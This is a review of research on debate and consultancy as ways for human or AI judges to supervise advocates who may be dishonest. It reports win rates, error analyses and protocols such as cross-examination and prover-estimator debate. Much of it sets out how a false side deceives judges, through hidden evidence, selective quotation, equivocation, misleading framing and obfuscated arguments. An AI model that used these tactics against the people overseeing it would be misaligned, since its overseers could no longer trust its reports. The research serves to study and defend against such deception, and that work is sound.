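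For each format, the results below use the settings that accepted the largest number of true claims while more than 80% of the claims they accepted were true. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
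| True claims rejected | 23 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| False claims rejected | 26 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

With full trees, the false side succeeded only once in 25 attempts, but the judges also rejected more than half of the true claims. These counts follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Ought published for full trees. The same judgments look very different under other settings.

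| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| Median above 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

The false side succeeds 4% of the time under the first rule and 32% under the second, though the judges' answers are the same. Anyone who combines several judges' answers should choose the rule before collecting data, or choose it using one set of claims and test it on another.

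The judgments gave some indication of which claims were false. The 25th-percentile judgment of the weakest step was below 25% for nine false claims but only one true claim. But judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false.

Ought reviewed nine false claims that had passed under the 25th-percentile rule, though its published rates imply that only eight passed. In eight of the nine, judges failed to notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was too complicated. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three of the mistakes, and badly chosen rebuttals contributed to two.

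One of the nine was the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review stated what was missing. Splitting an argument into steps doesn't help if each step looks sound and the judge has to notice that something is missing.

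### When judges see only the false side

If judges do equally well with and without a pair of opposing arguments, the arguments may have moved no one, or each may have moved many judges and the effects cancelled out. The false side's success rate also depends on how well its opponent argues. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated QuALITY questions before human judges. When the judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was a weak argument for the right one.

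To find out how persuasive a false argument is, researchers have to show it to some judges on its own. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT wrote an explanation of whether each claim was true, and was wrong for 22% of them. On those claims, people were right 49% of the time with no help and 35% of the time after reading the wrong explanation. A separate group, who read one explanation for each side, was right 56% of the time. A study that tested only the pair of explanations would have missed the 14-point drop in accuracy from the wrong explanation alone. Each group had only 16 people, though, and the wrong explanations were ChatGPT's mistakes, not lies it had been told to defend.

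*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar contrast. Judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. The consultant defended the wrong answer only about half the time, so the rate for dishonest consultants alone was probably higher.

One-sided explanations also mislead AI judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that had to accept or reject candidate answers. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points, so trying to persuade gave no extra benefit. The rejection rate fell by about 20 points for open-source judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they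 came with explanations.

A complete design needs four groups of judges. One group sees no arguments, one sees only the argument for the true answer, one sees only the argument for the false answer, and one sees both. Parrish and colleagues released the arguments from their single-turn study, so someone could run the two missing conditions without hiring any writers.

### Why the arguments made so little difference

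Michael and colleagues later got better results from live debates about the same kind of story. They suggested that the written arguments may not have helped because judges had access to the story, writers didn't have to defend their arguments against repeated criticism, and judges couldn't ask questions. Parrish and colleagues had suspected that too many of the questions were arguable.

The evidence best supports the first explanation, that the information gap was too small. Khan and colleagues also used hard QuALITY questions but hid the stories. Human judges were right 60% of the time from the question alone and 88% with debates, including fixed three-round transcripts. Carro and colleagues' science debates were also fixed transcripts, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. They reduced errors among judges who had no source text to skim.

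But neither result isolates the effect of the arguments. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study could show judges verified quotations, and no group of human judges saw the quotations alone. Since quotations helped in the single-turn study even when judges had the story, they may account for much of the 28-point gain. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges for weeks and kept the best 21 of 30. A cleaner test would hide the story and compare judges who see only the quotations with judges who also see the arguments.

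It's harder to say whether the writers needed more pressure to answer criticism. The two-turn study doesn't settle this because it reused first-round arguments from the single-turn study, whose writers had no reason to expect a reply. Rebuttals could still expose a lie, but they couldn't deter writers who didn't expect them. Debate helped in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, but those debates had three rounds and the judges had no story to skim, so either difference could explain why.

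The experiment by Si and colleagues offers some evidence that rebuttals aren't essential. Its paired explanations didn't respond to each other, and readers had no source text. Across all the claims, including those ChatGPT had explained wrongly, people judged about 69% correctly with both explanations and 59% with none. But ChatGPT argued poorly for false answers. When asked to explain why a true claim was false, it sometimes just said that the claim was true. Paid writers wouldn't concede so readily, and readers might then need someone to rebut them.

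Arguable questions can explain only a small part of the result. Suppose arguments raise accuracy by 10 points on clear questions and have no effect on arguable ones. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated 13% of questions as disputable or wrongly marked. If that share of questions is arguable, the overall gain is still 8.7 points. If 30% are arguable, the gain is 7 points, and to cancel it the arguments would have to lower accuracy on the arguable questions by about 23 points, which seems unlikely.

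Khan and colleagues compared fixed debates with debates in which the human judge could comment after each round, and found identical accuracy. This surprised them, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. But their debaters were language models from 2023 and early 2024, and skilled human debaters might make better use of a judge's questions.

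## Live argument before a judge who can ask questions

Most of the people answering the judge's questions at New York University were competitive debaters. Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, in which a single consultant argued with no opponent. They also collected sessions in which GPT-4 argued, much less skilfully. The false side won about 16% of the human debates, while dishonest human consultants won 40% of their sessions.

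### One debate, turn by turn

At the start of a debate, the judge saw only the question and the two answers, and gave each answer a probability. Both debaters then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Michael and colleagues chose simultaneous openings after pilot sessions, so that neither side could frame the story first and the dishonest debater had to commit to an account before knowing what the honest one would reveal. After the openings, the debaters took turns, each writing up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The judge saw each pair of speeches together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have given them away.

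After each round, the judge could comment, ask for evidence and change the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge then either stopped or gave up 0.05 points to continue.

Michael and colleagues picked several debates at random for their appendix. One concerns "Cosmic Yo-Yo", a story about two spacemen who come to collect an asteroid and find a woman called Starre living on it. The judge had to decide why she had a right to claim it. The correct answer was that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. The false answer was that her grandfather had bought it for her. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

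In the openings, the debater with the right answer quoted Starre stating the common-law rule almost word for word. The opponent asserted that the grandfather had bought the asteroid, but the only verified quotations in that statement were names. The judge gave the right answer an 85% chance and asked the opponent to respond to the quotation. The opponent replied that Starre was lying to get out of a marriage. The judge raised that chance to 91% and asked for evidence of the lie and the purchase. In the third round, the opponent strung together fragments about weddings on asteroids, none of which mentioned a purchase, and the judge stopped at 99%.

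Under the scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, this judge would have scored −0.23 by stopping after the openings and −0.19 after the second round, and actually scored −0.11 after the third. Both extra rounds therefore improved the score despite the 0.05t penalty. A judge who is 90% sure gains by continuing if another round is likely to raise that to 92%. A judge at 50% has to expect to become about 63% sure of either answer.

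Consultancy worked the same way, except that the one consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn and quote 500, to match two debaters' combined limits. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was right.

Michael and colleagues had also piloted debates in which the judge couldn't intervene. Debaters relitigated points because they couldn't tell whether they had already won them, judges were confused about basic things that nobody cleared up, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. But these trials were informal, and the main study had no group of silent judges, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed.

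### How often the false side won

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions between people | 154 | 96 |
| Judge right | 84% | 74% |
| False side's success rate | 16% | 40% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error of final judgments | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The 74% accuracy for consultancy averages over honest and dishonest consultants. If the two groups were equally large, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, since (88 + 60) / 2 = 74. Consultants were assigned sides at random, so the split may have been uneven. If between 40 and 56 of the 96 consultants were dishonest, judges' accuracy with honest consultants would be between about 84% and 93%.

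Judges therefore did about as well with an honest consultant (88%) as with a debate (84%), and perhaps slightly better. Debate helped only when the consultant would have been lying, where it raised accuracy from 60% to 84%. The benefit of debate thus depends on how often consultants lie. If we take these rates at face value, consultancy would match debate if about one consultant in seven were dishonest (88 − 28/7 = 84).

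Debates were also about a tenth shorter than consultancies, at roughly 3,600 characters against 4,000 (characters per round multiplied by the number of rounds). Debates had fewer rounds, but debaters wrote more in each one than consultants did (1,319 characters against 1,004, out of an allowed 1,500). The difference in quotation was larger, with consultants revealing more of the story but still leaving judges worse informed. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote constantly because judges have little reason to believe their bare claims, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it.

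Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and the share of their final judgments that were right, with judgments grouped into ten-point bands of confidence. Judges in both formats were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. In debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. At lower confidence levels, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies.

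Because of this overconfidence, consultancy judges averaged −1.24, even though they were right 74% of the time. A judge who reports 50% and stops immediately does better, scoring −1. Had the consultancy judges always reported 74% confidence in their answers, they would have averaged −0.83 before any penalty for rounds. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for roughly 0.15 of the difference, and most of the rest came from judges who were far too sure of a wrong answer. Under this scoring rule, a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6.

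The judges differed widely in skill. Each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. Both later said they had co-written the study. Without their debates, the judges' accuracy falls to about 80%. The gap between debate and consultancy might not shrink by as much, because they also judged consultancies.

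### Should a silent consultant win half the time?

When the paper came out, some readers thought the dishonest consultants' 40% win rate was suspiciously low. The judge starts at 50–50, so a dishonest consultant could win half the time by refusing to answer questions and leaving the judge to guess. On this view, consultants who had read the story and were trying to deceive the judge did worse than if they had said nothing.

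The study's lead author replied that the judge can see which answer the consultant has to defend. An honest consultant has every reason to talk, so one who refuses is almost certainly dishonest, and the judge can pick the other answer. A consultant who stayed silent would therefore win far less than half the time.

The reply is right, and it also changes what 40% should be compared with. The 50% baseline is for a judge who hears from nobody. Once a consultant has taken a side, a liar's success rate could range from 0%, if judges recognised every liar, to 88%, if judges believed liars as often as they believed honest consultants. At 88%, judges would have been right only half the time overall, because they would have believed true and false answers equally often. The liars' 40% was a little below the middle of that range.

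Judges often failed to identify a liar, but their error rate was still about 10 points lower than if they had guessed. This figure is weak evidence of how often a trusted adviser could get away with lying, because these judges knew that half of the consultants were dishonest and treated everyone with suspicion. People who expected fewer lies would probably believe more of them.

If judges believe honest consultants 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time, then in at least 28% of cases (88 + 40 − 100) the judge would have believed either consultant, so whether the judge was right depended on which one they happened to get.

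One complaint about assigned consultancy is that it is too weak a comparison for debate. *Open consultancy*, an essay about supervising untrusted AI systems, proposes a stronger one, in which an advocate trained to be as convincing as possible picks its own answer. If the truth is usually easier to argue, such an advocate will usually choose it. The essay puts a 70% probability on a model trained this way beating debate on QuALITY questions.

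The human results support the premise on average, since true answers were more than twice as convincing as false ones. But on questions where the judge would have believed either side, an advocate that wanted to mislead would lose little by choosing the false answer. A critic commenting beneath the essay similarly objects that a lone consultant may be able to make both answers convincing, whereas in a debate the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%.

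Michael and colleagues assigned sides equally so that judges in both formats would have the same 50–50 starting point and their accuracy could be compared directly. If the advocate were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, and that score wouldn't measure the judge's ability to supervise. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable way to measure what an opponent adds, but if debate beats it, that doesn't show debate is the best available method.

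### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues reread every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes. Their percentages are consistent with 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so each session accounts for about four percentage points. A session could have several tags, and the table leaves out a few of the rarer tags.

| Cause | Consultancy errors (%) | Debate errors (%) |
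|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | – |
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 20 | 46 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20 | 38 |
| False side played to a mistaken intuition | 24 | 29 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 0 | 21 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 | 17 |
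| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4 | 8 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8 | 8 |
| Honest side said something false and the judge found out | 4 | 8 |

Missing evidence was the main problem in consultancies. The 52% is 13 sessions, and dishonest consultants won about 19, so in roughly two-thirds of their wins the judge never saw some important evidence. Rhetoric and style accounted for only two errors in each format.

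A persistent judge could sometimes get the evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a consultancy about the story "Muck Man", the question was what people mainly gained by becoming "changelings", whose bodies doctors had altered for life on other planets. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers. By the fifth round, the judge was 75% convinced of the false answer. But each verified quotation came with numbers showing its position in the story, and the judge used them to ask for the text between quotations. The consultant supplied the start of one sentence and all of the next, but left out the end of the first. The judge noticed the gap and demanded the whole passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine rounds, more than twice the average number, the judge was 90%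 sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as unusual for a consultancy.

In a debate, the honest debater has to supply the missing passage, and in 11 of the 24 errors they did it badly. Honest debaters also lost by getting things wrong. In a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", the debater with the right answer said some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter, when they had been on Mars. The debater admitted having read too quickly, but the judge treated the mistake as a lie and ended 90% sure of the wrong answer. In another debate, the debater with the right answer did lie, and the opponent exposed it. The original debate proposal called for judges to vote against anyone they caught lying. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to do this, because honest debaters make mistakes, but judges mostly did it anyway.

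Stopping too soon looks easier to fix. One judge ended a debate about "The Avenger" after the opening statements with 70% on the wrong answer, and remarked that they wouldn't normally switch sides after one round. Another round would have lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points and given the honest debater a chance to reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the opening statements and whenever the judge changes sides. If that had corrected all eight debates in which judges stopped too soon, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

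That is a best case, though, because the error analysis covers only the sessions that went wrong. Some judges stopped after one round and were right. In a randomly chosen debate about "The Five Hells of Orion", for example, the judge went from 50% to 99% on the right answer after the openings. To know whether early stopping is harmful, someone would have to compare the error rate of one-round debates with that of longer ones, which the public archive from Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023), *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, makes possible.

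Michael and colleagues predict from these errors that better advocates will improve debate, because honest debaters will stop overlooking evidence, and worsen consultancy, because dishonest consultants will hide evidence more effectively. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern of mistakes with AI advocates and human judges. Most wrong verdicts in debates came from poor quotations by the correct side, while the most common cause in consultancies was the judge's failure to extract key evidence.

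The prediction about debate is less certain than the one about consultancy, because dishonest debaters would improve too. It's also easy to see what an honest debater should have quoted once you know the answer and have the whole story. Khan and colleagues did find that judges became more accurate as AI debaters got better at winning, and less accurate as consultants did. But Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, points out that their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerates the harm from stronger consultants. He reports that the debate result held up in a follow-up study with a better-calibrated judge.

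### How far the numbers can be trusted

The ten-point accuracy gap between debate and consultancy is statistically fragile. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04, but one more wrong verdict in the debates would raise it to about 0.06 on the same test. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 0 to 21 points. The false side succeeded in 16% of debates (interval about 11% to 22%) and 40% of dishonest consultancies (27% to 54%, assuming that half of the consultants were dishonest). The data therefore can't rule out that dishonest consultants fool judges half the time. The difference between these two rates is less likely to be chance than the difference in overall accuracy, but it ignores the honest consultants whom suspicious judges wrongly rejected.

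These calculations also treat every session as independent, although sessions often shared a story, a question or a judge. Michael and colleagues found little sign that the choice of story or question determined the outcome, and after adjusting for differences between judges they still got p = 0.0487. The sample was small because each debate took about two hours of people's time, as the lead author estimated.

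The researchers also introduced the two formats at different times, debate in February and consultancy in June, after some participants had left and others had joined. By the time the group held regular feedback sessions, its members were experienced at debate but still learning consultancy. With more practice at consultancy, judges might have caught more liars, but consultants might also have lied better, so it isn't clear which way this biases the comparison. A new study could avoid the problem by randomly assigning each session to a format from the start.

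The false side's 16% in debates may be too low for another reason. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. The randomly chosen transcripts contain at least one clear case of giving up. In a debate about "The Princess and the Physicist", the dishonest debater spent the entire second speech asking the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. Losing debaters had little at stake beyond their place on a leaderboard. We can't tell from the transcripts how much better they might have done, because we would have to invent a stronger lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have answered it. The 16% is best read as what capable students and researchers achieved with moderate effort.

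Finally, the judges had no prior opinions about these stories, and a single quotation could often expose a lie. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* partly addresses the first limitation, since its judges already held views about COVID-19 and still did ten points better with debate than with consultancy. Tests with AI judges on other kinds of question have been less favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, and Michael reports that DeepMind researchers found no benefit on questions with no source text to quote.

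A New York University team also tried to widen the gap in understanding by having people who couldn't program judge arguments about what a piece of code would output. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because the language models they used as advocates couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

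## The tactics of the false side, and what counters them

Judges of debates about stories can catch many lies because a sentence in the story contradicts them. The physics puzzles that OpenAI researchers used in 2019 and 2020 had no such sentences, so an honest debater had to win by reasoning. The team ran these debates to find dishonest strategies that work. Whenever a debater found one, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. Barnes and Christiano list the tactics debaters found and give a countermeasure for all but one.

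The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes on a debate. They set the target this high because they wanted rules that give honesty a clear advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't have shown. They published no win rates, so their debates show which tactics are possible, but not how often each succeeds or how close the judges came to 90%. The researchers also did much of the debating themselves, so few people tested each countermeasure.

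### Evading, framing, repeating and overstating

At first, debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Judges didn't reliably find the right answer, even when they were careful, could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. One reason was that the false side avoided questions. In one exchange, a dishonest debater pretended not to understand a question and then asked a different one to take control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had dealt with, and debaters often just restated their most persuasive points.

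The team responded with structured rounds. Each debater stated an answer and the claims that supported it, then objected to the other side's claims. The next round covered only one disputed claim, which the debaters broke into smaller claims, and so on. Whoever won the last round won the debate, and by then the dispute was meant to be narrow enough for the judge to settle. This made it harder to change the subject. The team's next problem was that debaters could still reinterpret a specific claim after committing to it.

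The false side can also mislead with claims that are all true. Take the puzzle about the ice cube with an air bubble, where the water level stays the same when the ice melts. A debater who has to argue that it rises could make three claims (this example is invented): part of the ice sticks out of the water, that part runs into the glass when it melts, and adding water to a glass raises the level. Nobody can refute any of these, but they leave out that the submerged part takes up less room once it has melted. Under the structured rules, an honest debater who has to pick one claim to attack will lose.

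The OpenAI team found this tactic most effective when the false side set out its framework first and the honest debater could only criticise it. They therefore had both sides present their cases at the same time. They also added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed. The honest debater can choose to continue on that question and explain the missing fact about the submerged ice. Barnes and Christiano list this as a solution but don't report how often it worked.

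Structured rounds gave dishonest debaters a way to stall. If a coin toss decides who picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question after every toss they win and keep the debate from reaching a claim simple enough to judge. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. If only one debater is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. A debater can still stall under this rule, but only by giving up some of their score each time.

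Debaters can also overstate how sure they are. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the opponent says 99.99%. The opponent's figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the opponent wins 98% of the time. Scoring both debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome removes this advantage. With base-2 logarithms, the opponent gains 0.03 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses 7.6 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12.

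### Shifting between meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first range or 5 and 7 for the second. Both claims are true if "between" includes the end points, but then the total counts 5 twice.

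An opponent could point this out because the example is so small. The physics debates were harder. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub, and the debaters disagree about whether water spills over when the air escapes. The false side argued that the water must spill because the iceberg's displacement increases. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because the ice sinks lower. But the water needn't spill, since the air below the waterline had been taking up room too. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

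Asking for a definition doesn't always help, because the debaters had only about 250 characters to describe a concept that might be new to the judge. "Displacement" was also ambiguous, since it could refer to the volume or weight of water or air. The judge couldn't simply rule against whoever used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters used them too.

The team countered with cross-examination. Under the rules, a copy of the debater is saved whenever they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent has since attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. In the team's version of the primes example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the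 way the debater added up the two ranges. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

In the iceberg example, the opponent asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together. If it refers to the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases.

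The researchers said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no numbers. It suits language models because a developer can rerun a model on the transcript up to any earlier point. People are harder to copy, so human debates need a substitute. One option is that when a debater gives an unexpected answer, both sides return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, which requires good faith from both. The other is to have a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answer for the debater. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, but an opponent could abuse it by asking something so obscure that even two honest teammates would answer differently.

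The method deals with ambiguity in what the debaters say, but the puzzle can be ambiguous too. To keep debates from turning into arguments about its wording, Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask a "question-definer" what the puzzle meant. The question-definer ruled on this without knowing the answer or the state of the debate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The tactic without a countermeasure appeared in a debate about whether one pipe squirts water farther than another, in which Barnes argued both sides. The false side's case relied on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Because of a separate argument about perpetual motion, Barnes was fairly sure the case was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

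An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false answer whose flaw neither advocate can locate, though both know the conclusion is wrong. It defeats structured debate because an argument counts as sound under the rules if the opponent can't show where it fails. If that rule were changed, the false side could defeat any long honest argument by insisting that it contains an error somewhere.

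Barnes and Christiano describe a way to argue for a false answer. The advocate picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the assigned answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge accepts the claim. The advocate then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those statements in the same way.

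Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer and A some statement that neither side can settle. The advocate asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, one of these must be false, but the opponent can only guess which. To defend "A", the advocate picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A". The advocate splits "if A, then F" the same way, which makes four statements, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false, so an opponent picking at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

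The large number RSA-2048 is a more concrete example. It is the product of two primes, but there is no known efficient method for finding them. An honest debater can show that it has factors by running a quick test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and argues that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of those claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, so the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. The judge can examine step after step of either argument and will almost never find a mistake.

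In this case an honest debater might still win by explaining that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a comparable difference in their physics debates. They considered two possible signs that an argument is obfuscated, that it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the belief and that it has many steps that all have to hold. Honest arguments can have both features. A physicist may reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a quite different explanation for a layperson. The researchers also wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps before it was half finished.

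Long arguments also require more certainty than judges can reasonably have. If each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. At 96% per step, it falls to 29%. In those honest arguments, the two sides' estimates for the final steps differed by at most about four percentage points, so the result depended on whether the judge was 96% or nearly 100% sure.

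The same problem undermines the counting example from the original debate proposal, in which the opponent always points to the half of the range whose prime count is wrong. Suppose neither debater can count exactly except in small ranges, and the false side overstates the total by eight. It can spread the excess evenly, so that its count is about four too high for each half and about two too high for each quarter. Once the debaters have divided the range into 1,024 parts, only about eight contain an error, so an opponent who had to guess at every split will reach a correct part about 99% of the time.

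Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. That is worrying, but the evidence comes from a few people judging their own examples. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories. There, an honest debater could usually refute a claim by quoting the text, without finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. This tactic may therefore never appear in a study that uses stories, even if the advocates are skilled.

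### What later theory has solved

One way to prevent obfuscation is to have debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person can check, as the 2023 protocols for doubly efficient debate do. This requirement limits debate to arguments short enough to write down, whereas the original hope was that judges could trust a huge argument after seeing a small part of it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept that hope by changing what the opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges only the last claim. At each stage, the prover gains or loses points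 according to how far off the estimate was and whether it named the right direction.

Suppose the prover says that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Nine of these claims are true, but neither debater knows which one is false. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which already implies that the number isn't prime. The prover can call one of these estimates too low. This gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw. If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true, and the prover would gain 0.1 every time.

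Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, using computation comparable to the prover's. But their bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten, so they assume that q stays small.

An honest prover wins only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which has since been corrected. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody should trust an argument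 that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right. But many of the honest physics arguments had dozens of steps, and a mistake in any one of them was enough to make the argument fail.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or pick a claim to examine. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her conclusion because 66 do. If most of them don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be mislabelled, so an opponent who doesn't know where the errors are can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers support her, a single error could overturn the result, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance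 of finding it. The opponent could then win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

When every claim rests on further claims, these chances multiply. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, a single run of the debate catches the lie at least one time in 64. About 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it, whereas checking everything would take about 970,000 (99³) checks.

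The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does and the protection holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it treats human judgments as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but not any knowledge of how they reach them. Long arguments in which every step matters therefore remain an unsolved problem under that assumption. Barnes and Christiano suspected this in 2020, when they wrote that judges could trust a large argument only if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

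In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether models can learn to play these games. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as prover and estimator on questions about stories. The smallest estimator was right about 60% of the time and showed no clear improvement, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, but also say that small models and shallow debates limited the experiment. The results can't separate these explanations. The experiment also didn't include arguments with hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether a well-trained estimator would stop obfuscation.

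### Tactics in debates about texts

When the advocates have a text that the judge can't see, the false side can leave things out, which is easier than constructing a complicated argument. A consultant with no opponent can do this almost freely. In the New York University consultancies, judges most often reached wrong verdicts because they failed to extract key evidence. Selective quotation also works by omission, as when the debater in "The Cool War" misled the judge with a genuine line.

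Michael and colleagues published advice from the participants' feedback sessions. It says judges should ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, giving line numbers, and to quote from parts of the story the consultant hasn't mentioned. This is slow, because a consultant could quote only up to 500 characters per turn from a story of about 27,700 characters, so four turns reveal at most about 7% of it. A judge who doesn't know where to look will probably miss the important passage.

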